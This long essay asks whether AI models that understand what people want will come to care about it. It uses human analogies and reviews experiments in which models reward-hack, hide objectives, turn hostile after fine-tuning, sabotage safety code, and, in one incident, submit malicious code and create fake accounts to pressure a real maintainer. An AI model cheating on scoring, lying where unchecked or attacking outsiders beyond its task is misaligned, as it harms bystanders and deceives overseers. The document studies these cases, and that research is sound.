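Former believers usually understand their old religion from the inside. In a 2010 Pew Research Center survey of religious knowledge, American atheists and agnostics, many of whom had grown up in a religion, answered about 21 of 32 questions correctly, compared with 16 for the public as a whole. Mormons and white evangelicals did better on the questions about Christianity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the researcher Linda LaScola interviewed five Protestant ministers who had lost their faith and were still preaching. These ministers could explain their churches' goals and serve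 them competently every Sunday, though they no longer believed in them.

Undercover agents have to understand a group's aims well enough to stay alive. Joseph Pistone of the FBI spent about six years among New York mafiosi, who trusted him enough to consider him for membership. His evidence helped convict more than a hundred people. William Queen, a federal agent who joined the Mongols motorcycle gang, recalled that when his mother died, the gang's members comforted him and his colleagues didn't. He became fond of some of the gang's members but still testified against the gang.

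The sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied when immersion leads people to adopt a group's goals. In the early 1960s they followed a small branch of the Unification Church in California as it sought converts. People who found the doctrine interesting but made no close friends in the group generally didn't join. Those who joined tended to have stronger ties to its members than to anyone outside, and had already been looking for religious answers to their problems. Lofland and Stark learned the doctrine thoroughly but never converted.

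Most people interested enough to attend the church's residential workshops still did not adopt its goals. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than a thousand people who went to one near London in 1979, and about nine in ten did not join.

### When understanding changes conduct

In most of these cases, understanding changed what people did when it connected with something they already wanted. The students probably disliked cruelty before they read Rachels, and the converts in California wanted company and religious answers before they heard the doctrine. Pistone came to know as much about the Mafia as many of its members, but he used the knowledge to serve the FBI because he already shared the bureau's aims.

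The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can invent an earlier motive to explain a change after it has happened. The rule is informative only if there is separate evidence that the motive was there first. Lofland and Stark had such evidence, because they met many of the converts before those people joined. For the students, the earlier motive remains a reasonable guess.

Immersion in a group also suggests that the rule is incomplete. A lonely person may join a church for the company and, after some years, come to care about its mission for its own sake. People can therefore acquire new goals while learning about a group, though friendship, habit and taking part seem to contribute more to this change than accurately understanding the group's goals.

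These cases partly support optimism about AI. If an AI already cares a little about what its makers want, understanding their wishes better could make a real difference to how it behaves, as proposals about a basin of attraction assume. But the human cases give no reason to expect that understanding alone would make an AI care if it didn't care at all.

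## What must match for the analogies to apply to AI

Whether a human case tells us anything about an AI depends on why understanding failed to move the person. If the same cause operates in AI training, a similar result is likely. If it doesn't, the case shows only that such a mind is possible. Four features go a long way towards explaining the human cases, and a language model shares some of them only in part:

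| | Childless biologist who ignores fitness | Swindler | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process supplied the motives and another the knowledge | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The motives formed before the understanding | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| Nothing rewarded caring about the goal | Yes | Others rewarded decent conduct | Training rewards good conduct |
| No existing motive for the knowledge to engage | Yes | Perhaps a weak one | Disputed |

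Selection acting on genomes shaped the biologist's appetites over thousands of generations, while she learned biology from lectures and books. Selection had no access to what she learned there. A language model's developers adjust the same network throughout its training, so later training can act on a concept of honesty that the network formed while learning to predict text. Genes probably can't act on the ideas people learn in this way. The stages of training still differ, since pretraining rewards accurate prediction and later training rewards conduct.

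Nothing ever rewarded the biologist's ancestors for caring about inclusive fitness, whereas the swindler's parents and teachers probably praised him for telling the truth, and the courts threatened to punish him for stealing. But they could respond only to what they saw him do, so he learned to behave well when people could check.

AI developers have the same difficulty. Suppose raters give a model 8 points for an honest answer, 10 for a flattering lie that they believe, and 0 for a lie that they catch. Suppose also that they would catch a lie in 950 of 1,000 conversations. A model that is always honest earns 8,000 points. A model that lies only in the other 50 conversations earns 950 × 8 + 50 × 10 = 8,100, so training would slightly favour it. Even if a successful lie earned only 8 points, both models would earn 8,000, and developers could not tell them apart by their scores.

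### Knowledge before motives

A model learns from an enormous number of complaints, apologies, contracts and advice columns before raters first score its answers, so it can usually already tell what someone asking for help wants. Evolution worked in the opposite order, because people had their appetites long before Hamilton explained what selection favours. This makes contraception a weaker analogy for AI. People may ignore inclusive fitness because they learned about it late, or because selection couldn't act on the idea, and neither explanation applies to a goal that a model learned about in pretraining.

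A model's makers can also give it far more guidance than evolution gave us. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* made this point about Ev, the designer in Byrnes's story who sets up humanity and then leaves. Ev gives people little more than basic desires for things like food and comfort. Language models learn from a vast record of what people want, and some developers also train them on a written specification of how to behave.

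But a model can learn about a goal early without adopting it. In pretraining, a network has to predict both a scammer's emails and the victim's replies, so it improves its score by understanding both people, and the scoring doesn't favour the victim. A law student who has mastered criminal procedure can use that knowledge equally well as a prosecutor or a defence lawyer. Similarly, pretraining gives the model a concept of what people want, which developers can build on, but later training still has to make the model care about what people want.

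The order also helps only with goals that the model learned about in training. By the time a released model receives a new company policy or a user's wedding plans, its motives have already formed. It is then much like a student who first hears of inclusive fitness at eighteen, unless training gave it a general wish to do what people ask. If it has that wish, a new instruction could change what it does, much as learning about factory farms seems to have changed what some students bought.

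### Learning within a lifetime

The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that human learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. They helped develop shard theory, which Filan (2023) described as focusing on what the two kinds of learning have in common. According to this theory, a person's values are desires that different situations activate. These desires form as rewarding experiences strengthen the thoughts that led to them. For example, a girl who spends happy afternoons with her grandmother may come to want her grandmother's company for its own sake, rather than as a way of getting pleasure.

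Turner also wrote the post arguing that genes can't easily reach the ideas a brain learns. If he is right, no gene could make the girl love her grandmother in particular. She must have learned that love, with help from simpler rewards such as warmth, food and a friendly face. AI training also strengthens whatever led to a high score, so a model that scored well by helping people might come to care about helping them. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the engineers' choice of network and training method, not to the training itself.

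This comparison is better in one important respect, because the learner's motives and knowledge develop together. It is also more encouraging, since most children come to care about at least a few other people, while hardly anyone adopts inclusive fitness as a goal.

It doesn't remove the counterexamples, though. Swindlers also learned within a lifetime, mostly from people who wanted them to be honest. And genes gave the girl a lot to start with, since babies find faces, voices and cuddles rewarding without being taught to. If kindness depends on rewards like these, engineers would have to supply an equivalent, and it isn't clear what that would be.

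Adults also behave well partly because of the people around them. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer risks losing their reputation and perhaps their licence. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are still not constrained by the social norms and institutions that apply to people. So even if a model learned exactly as a child does, it might behave worse than an adult with the same motives.

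The comparison also assumes that future systems will learn in roughly the way present ones do. Pope is fairly confident they will. According to a reader's summary of his essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thinks current methods could lead to human-level AI, and that improvements in ability usually work well with existing alignment methods. Yudkowsky doubts that current methods will reach that level. If he is right, lessons from today's training may not apply to the systems that matter most.

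### Predicting people and being like them

A simpler reason a language model might resemble people is that it learned to produce the kind of text they write. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argued against this inference, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A person can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" after one multiplication, but a model that has seen only "8,633 =" has to find the factors. Someone asked to make up a nonsense word can say anything, while a predictor has to work out which word that person will choose. Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if a system trained on a task so unlike being human ended up thinking as humans do.

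Yudkowsky also imagined an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She can make the same mistakes when she plays you without being as error-prone as you are. The example also works for motives, since an actress playing a devoted nurse has to know what such a nurse would do but doesn't have to care about patients. If language models are like her, they too can understand a goal without adopting it.

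Commenters mostly agreed that prediction training keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. Some objected that Yudkowsky had moved from a claim about the training task to a claim about the system it produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly criticizes people who dismiss AI systems as mere next-word predictors. It argues that people are predictors in the same sense, because our brains predict what we will sense next, yet nobody concludes that a mother cares only about accurate predictions.

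Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* preferred to call the trained model a simulator, the pseudonymous writer janus's term for a model that can produce many characters by continuing text about them. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* contrasts simulators with the motivational systems that early alignment writers imagined, such as an agent with a built-in goal.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that a system can predict decent people without being decent. An assistant built from such a system could still have decent motives, because developers train it further, and that training may make one of the characters it can portray its default.

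### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, argue that this is roughly what happens. They compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand the psychology of every character in a story. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. They compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

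The theory explains some otherwise puzzling behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to some of the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It is hard to see why anyone would train a model to say that, but the promise makes sense if the model was drawing on human characters.

If this theory is right, whether the AI has adopted a goal depends on whether we mean the underlying network or the Assistant, the character it portrays. The network can portray good or bad characters without sharing their goals, just as a novelist can. But if the Assistant is a kind character, it cares about the people it talks to, in whatever sense a character can care. Developers wouldn't have to create that concern from nothing, because human writing is full of people who have it. When the Assistant learned what a user needed, it would already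 have a motive to help, as a kind person would.

Human writing also describes many swindlers and murderous machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with text about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that the model's later training had encouraged this goal. They also cite Tice and others, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. So although pretraining doesn't reward kindness, the choice of text can affect how kind the assistant is.

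The theory is reassuring only if nothing in the system except the Assistant has goals. Some people picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and might take it off. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

Marks and colleagues report a test that counts against the purest version of the second view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a dice problem of a kind the model liked, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model finished the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same network usually gave the two results about equal chances in many variants of the test. The Assistant's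 preferences had apparently affected words that were supposed to be the user's. A neutral predictor would not do this, but the result is no sign of alien goals, since the Assistant already had this preference.

The theory may describe future systems less well. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning, without human games, have reached superhuman strength at chess, so a system can pursue a goal without drawing on a human character. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training after pretraining would make this more likely. Their impression is that the theory was no worse a guide in 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will continue.

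### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes agrees that imitation makes today's language models fairly decent, and he rejects Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view of them. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that this decency won't survive in artificial superintelligence (ASI). He expects ASI to be a ruthless sociopath, meaning a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever that benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

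Byrnes asks how an AI could do something as difficult as building an innovative company over several years. It couldn't succeed by acting at random, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may search for actions that lead to the results it wants, which he calls consequentialism, or it may copy what skilled humans do.

A search for actions that achieve an objective can turn up anything that works, including drugging someone by force if the objective is to make them happy. A rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught, as with the model that lies only in the 50 conversations nobody can check. Byrnes says researchers who built systems of this kind before language models became dominant will remember them behaving like this, unless the programmers made a special effort to prevent it.

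People also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave us social instincts as well. An AI trained purely on reward would have no such instincts unless its designers worked out how to provide them, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how. This is a much better use of the psychopath comparison than one that relies on prison studies, because it doesn't depend on whether real psychopaths lack the relevant feelings.

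Copying people avoids the problem, because most of the people a model copies aren't ruthless. A language model can copy them directly, since a system that predicts the next word can output that word. Byrnes thinks humans can't learn this way. A child who can predict what her father will say still has to work out how to move her own mouth and throat to say it.

From this he concludes that there are two possible futures. In the first, language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, so they never go far beyond what humans have written, and superintelligence comes from another kind of AI that relies on search. In the second, someone modifies language models to go far beyond human data, which he thinks would require the full power of search. He expects ruthlessness in both cases, unless researchers find a way to prevent it. When he wrote this in February 2026, he thought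 the first future was more likely.

### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Eight months later, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its internal models had produced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that they covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution.

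The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the release the "Mathocalypse". It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working on since about 2009. Roughly, the conjecture is that for certain systems of equations, finding a solution that satisfies 1% of the equations is extremely hard, even when some solution satisfies 99% of them. According to Aaronson's (2026) account of her lectures on the proof, earlier attempts had used two known mathematical codes and got stuck. The AI discovered a new code that avoids their limitations.

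It would be hard to call that copying. In another case, Quanta Magazine reports that people used AI to help find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. A system that only repeated what mathematicians had written would have repeated the mistake. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

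Byrnes wrote that models relying on imitation would "never be able to figure things out way beyond the human-created training data". Language models have now gone well beyond that data in mathematics. Either they no longer rely mainly on imitation, or imitation can achieve more than he thought.

One of his readers had already suggested the second explanation, that a perfect imitator of people would invent things because people do. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but not the process by which Joe gets from one to the other. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people studying the subject would learn category theory and all the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody had yet invented.

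Nobody can tell from the finished proofs which explanation is right. But if Byrnes is correct about the limits of imitation, only his second future fits the facts, because developers must already have found a way for language models to use powerful search. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more heavily than before.

In the same discussion, Byrnes made a narrower claim. He thinks that millions of language models as we know them, sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, could not develop new sciences as humanity did. The proofs are far from disproving this, because people chose the problems and each solution took only hours. Mowshowitz adds that nobody has yet shown that AI is better than people at deciding what to conjecture.

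If the second future has begun, then by Byrnes's argument models will become more ruthless as they rely more on search. Mathematics is a poor place to look for this, because a computer can check a formal proof, and a ruthless search for a valid proof just produces a valid proof. Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design computer chips. In business, a model has more to gain from behaving badly. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This fits Byrnes's argument, but human executives have done the same, so a character drawn from human writing might have done it without search.

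The dispute is therefore about whether a decent character can survive a great deal of further learning. Byrnes thinks that as models in the box kept learning, the influence of pretraining would fade until their behaviour depended entirely on whatever objective selected their new ideas. The reader who disagreed with him pointed out that people pursue goals and invent things without becoming ruthless. A woman of fifty may be just as kind as she was at fifteen, even though she has forgotten or revised much of what she believed then. On Byrnes's view, she can stay kind because her social instincts have been at work all along, whereas a model has only what it learned.

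Developers can try to make up for the missing instincts by rewarding decent conduct throughout a model's training, but this will work only as well as they can judge that conduct. In the rater example, the dishonest model gained 100 points by lying in the 50 conversations out of 1,000 that nobody could check. If its work became so advanced that the raters couldn't check 500 of the conversations, it would gain 1,000 points.

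## What experiments on language models show

With a language model, unlike a person, researchers can stop a task halfway, ask a copy of the model whether the plan is acceptable, change one fact in the model's notes, and run it again from the same point 25 times. Several teams have used such methods to study models that seem to know what people want but do something else.

When a model can describe what people want but acts otherwise, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have no motive to do what people want, just as a swindler may have no motive to be honest. It may have that motive but also a stronger one, like an ethicist who condemns eating meat but eats it anyway. Or what the model says may be separate from what guides its actions. A company's press officer can describe its safety policy accurately and in good faith even if nobody on the factory floor has read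 it. Similarly, some of a model's training may teach it how to answer questions about right and wrong, while the rest teaches it how to finish tasks.

These explanations predict different things. If the motive is present but outweighed, making the harm more obvious should sometimes change what the model does. If the motive is missing, making the harm more obvious won't change the model's behavior, though an order might. If the model's answers have little to do with its actions, developers could keep improving its answers without improving its actions.

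The simplest way to look for a gap is to compare a model's stated values with its choices. Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra did this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). For each combination of 56 values, 12 cultures and 11 social topics, they prepared one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They asked models how far they agreed with a value and then had them choose an action. The choices often didn't match the stated values, though the rate varied a great deal between models and situations. But the choices were hypothetical, so the study compares one kind of answer with another, like the French study that asked students both what was acceptable and what they would do. Evidence about conduct has to come from models that are carrying out a task.

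### Cheating and admitting it

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model o3 on automatically scored programming problems. One problem was to write a program that did a certain calculation very fast. o3's program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the clock so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when testers asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

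Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Older systems did this without knowing they were cheating. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game, for example, didn't know what the objects on the screen were or how people meant the game to be played. The language model o3 could usually have explained what was wrong with its plan, although on some tasks it reliably said afterwards that it had done what the user wanted. Runs on those tasks aren't evidence that a model can understand a goal without adopting it, because a model that misreads the user's wishes has not understood the goal.

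METR then tried to stop o3 from cheating by adding different instructions to one of the tasks, and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

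The natural explanation for how little these instructions mattered is that o3 had no motive to follow them. o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in about 30% on another set where it could read the whole scoring program. The low rate is weak evidence that o3 usually cared what its users wanted, because when it couldn't see how to fool the scoring, honest work was also the best way to get a high score.

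METR thinks the cause is that its tests looked more like the part of o3's training that rewarded high scores than the part that taught it to follow instructions. If so, o3's words and actions may have differed because the "no" came mostly from the instruction training and the plan mostly from the training that rewarded high scores. These results don't settle which explanation is right, but under any of them, o3 knew that the user would object and went ahead.

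o3 also gained nothing by cheating, because METR wasn't training it and gave it no reward for its scores. It was apparently doing what had earned rewards in the past. This makes it more like the people who enjoy sex while using contraception than like the swindler, who still gets the money.

METR paid skilled people to attempt the same tasks as o3 and offered them more money for better scores. It knows of only one case in which any of them cheated as o3 did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that. But most of them knew what the testers wanted and respected it, even though cheating would have earned them more money.

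*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's tests. o3 again cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to. OpenAI's older model o1-preview cheated second most, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five models had learned from vast amounts of human text, so understanding what users want doesn't explain why some cheated much more than others.

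### An attack on a stranger's project

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

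In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get in by the intended route and turned to a stranger's software project, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

While it did this, the model described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. If it believed they were invented, it wronged them out of ignorance. In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

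The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether continuing would harm a real person.

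About four of these additions were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on with all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the true rate is unlikely to be below about 86%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tried adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still continued in 3 of 25 replays, which they found concerning. But the instruction stopped it in the other 22, whereas knowing that a stranger would suffer had never stopped it. At that stage of the task, Mythos 5 seems to have had a fairly strong motive to follow instructions and no effective motive to spare the maintainer.

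### Before and after the attack begins

Anthropic's own replays, some of which began earlier, suggest that Mythos 5 cared at least somewhat about not harming people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model started the attack 83% of the time when it had no warning, but 13% of the time when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people.

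Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%. Anthropic called the effect "momentum". After several steps, the model took its own progress notes as confirmation that the approach had already been validated.

The fall from 83% to 13% is hard to explain if the motive was missing altogether, because something in the model gave the warning enough weight to prevent most of the attacks. The result fits better with a motive that was present but outweighed, with the balance shifting once the model had invested effort in a plan. Similarly, a salesman who would never set out to defraud a customer may keep quiet about a mistake in the contract once the sale has nearly gone through.

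A warning in the notes may instead have reduced attacks by hinting at what the testers wanted, or by leading the model to treat the situation as a test, rather than by prompting any concern for the developers. Researchers could check this by warning the model about a harmless side effect in equally solemn language. If attacks fell by as much, the mention of harm would explain little of the original drop.

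In the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues also found that six of the seven models they compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would hurt a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. A question that mentions harm may itself prompt a cautious answer, which may not reflect what the model was assuming while it worked.

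Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. In this respect, the models resemble the Connecticut prisoners who could take someone else's point of view when told to but didn't do so automatically. Inattention can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5, because the 16 additions gave it the facts and it carried on.

### Finding reasons to continue

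When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer wasn't, and many of its arguments were very poor. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In about half, it described the maintainer's openness to contributions as suspicious. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an invented world, even though that was the actual year.

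Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. In one set of replays, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every step. The further the task had gone, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though it had received no good evidence of this.

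They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job, whether or not it is true. They describe their evidence for this explanation as indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not accurately reflect what caused the models' actions.

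This challenges the hopeful argument in a way that contraception and psychopathy don't. A biologist's lack of interest in genetic fitness doesn't make her worse at calculating it. Loosemore expected that a machine's programmers could protest and make it doubt its conclusions, but Mythos 5 often explained away the evidence it had. In these cases, the model's aim of finishing the task seems to have distorted its understanding, so that knowledge which might have restrained it was no longer there when it acted.

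It also makes the incident a less clear example of knowing and not caring. A man who persuades himself that his victims are too rich to miss the money has partly lost the understanding that the argument requires. o3's cheating is a clearer example, because o3 admitted right after making its plan that the user wouldn't want it.

### Have newer models improved?

In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that three other models started the attack in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. To find out how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises in which a model has an approved target, has already failed several times, and could get further by attacking an outsider. They ran each exercise two to five times per model. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious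 code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
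| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that never attacked had different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, as one would hope from a model with the right motive. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work. A burglar who walks past a house because it has a strong lock isn't honest and might rob an easier one. GPT-5.5 might likewise have attacked if the exercises had been easier. The later and more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack.

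Anthropic's newer models look much better than Mythos 5 in the table, but they also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A person who drives carefully when he sees a police car may have reformed, or he may be driving carefully only because he saw the police. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the models' improvement comes from a real change in behaviour and how much from suspecting a test.

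GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked only because it thought no real person was on the other end. It still broke the limits of the exercise, and AISI's researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence anyway. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse in a case where the person was real.

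### When a description becomes a habit

In some experiments so far, models often did not act on what they knew. In others, models started to behave in a new way after training on documents that only described that behavior.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and a large team led from Anthropic invented 52 flaws in reward models, the automatic judges that score answers during reinforcement learning. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The team trained a language model on made-up documents about all 52 flaws and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also came to exploit the other five, though the team had not rewarded it for that.

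Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model showed five more. According to the documents, reward models favored all 52, so the model seems to have acquired a general disposition to do whatever reward models favor. The rewards probably produced much of the motivation, and the model learned from the documents which other behaviors it applied to. Something similar may have happened to the students in California, who perhaps already disliked cruelty and learned from a class that their lunch involved it.

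The model put chocolate in a soup recipe, which the user presumably didn't want. It still wrote a recipe, so its motive to help was present but outweighed. The team also trained the model to hide its aim when people asked about it, deliberately creating a gap between what it said and what guided its actions. Four groups of investigators knew only that something was wrong with the model, and three of them worked out what it was.

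Another Anthropic experiment left out the rewards. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues produced two sets of documents, one discussing a supposed tendency of Claude to cheat for high scores and the other saying that Claude doesn't do this. Neither set demonstrated cheating. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tampered with the tests meant to check their programs.

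This comes close to a case in which learning about a goal leads a model to adopt it, though its makers didn't want it to have that goal. The model had presumably learned from human writing that developers dislike cheating, but this didn't protect it against documents that described it as a cheat. The change was fairly shallow. The kind of further training that developers give commercial models removed the tampering and the deceptive reasoning, although some models still reasoned more than usual about how to get a high score. Because ordinary training restored good behaviour so easily, the original motive seems more likely to have been temporarily outweighed than lost, but the experiment can't rule out that the later training built a new one.

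In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues applied the same idea much earlier in training. They built models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text cut the rate at which these models chose harmful actions in test scenarios from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference between models trained with and without these documents but didn't eliminate it.

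The models trained without the extra documents chose badly 45% of the time, even though they had learned from human text full of information about what people want. The models only had to say what they would do, so the scenarios share the weakness of the dilemmas that researchers gave to psychopaths. A low rate of bad choices could mean that a model had acquired a better motive, or that it had learned which answer a good AI gives.

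### The same code for a different reason

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a model can infer how an AI behaves from examples alone, without the written descriptions used in the experiments with documents. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant gives the user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions.

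The most informative part is the control, in which the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to use in a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost no hostility. The code can't have caused the change by itself, since both models learned to write it. The change depended on what the code implied about its writer. Someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, while someone who gives it to a teacher on request is being helpful.

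This fits the theory that training selects a character well, and it suggests that the first model at least partly lacked a motive to help people when it gave those answers. But about 80% of its answers were not hostile, so it hadn't become a consistent villain. The main test also measured what the model said, and a model that talks about enslaving humans might not try to do it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also studied conduct. They trained a model on documents explaining how to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When they gave it code from a safety research project to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals,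 it sometimes reasoned privately about hostile aims and then replied that it wanted to be helpful.

As in Betley's study, the meaning of the act greatly affected how much the misbehaviour spread. When the researchers repeated the training with a line telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters. The explanation seems similar to why a boxer doesn't learn from hitting people in the ring that he is violent at home.

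So understanding affects a model's goals, but not in the way the hopeful argument needs. In these experiments, models changed when they were trained on descriptions or examples of what they themselves were like. The change could be for better or worse, and learning what their makers wanted did not determine which.

### Why contraception offers no parallel

Students who learn about inclusive fitness don't react to descriptions as these models did. Popular books often describe living things, including people, as machines for spreading genes, but hardly any readers decide to donate sperm as a result.

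Training a language model on a document adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts the document better, and those same parameters produce the model's behavior. An adjustment that makes the sentence "Claude cheats on tests" more likely can also make Claude more likely to cheat. Natural selection had no comparable way to change what people wanted through what they learned.

A closer human parallel is a 1975 study by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, in which teachers repeatedly told one class of schoolchildren that they were neat and tidy, and another class that they ought to be. The children who were told they were tidy dropped less litter afterwards. One small study of litter is weak evidence, but like the experiments on models, it separates a description of oneself from knowledge of what others want.

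The contraception case fits better when a model receives new information after training. Mythos 5 got the facts about the maintainer from its notes, which changed what it could write about the attack but not its weights. Once the attack had begun, the facts had little effect on its conduct, much as a biology lecture has little effect on how many children a student has.
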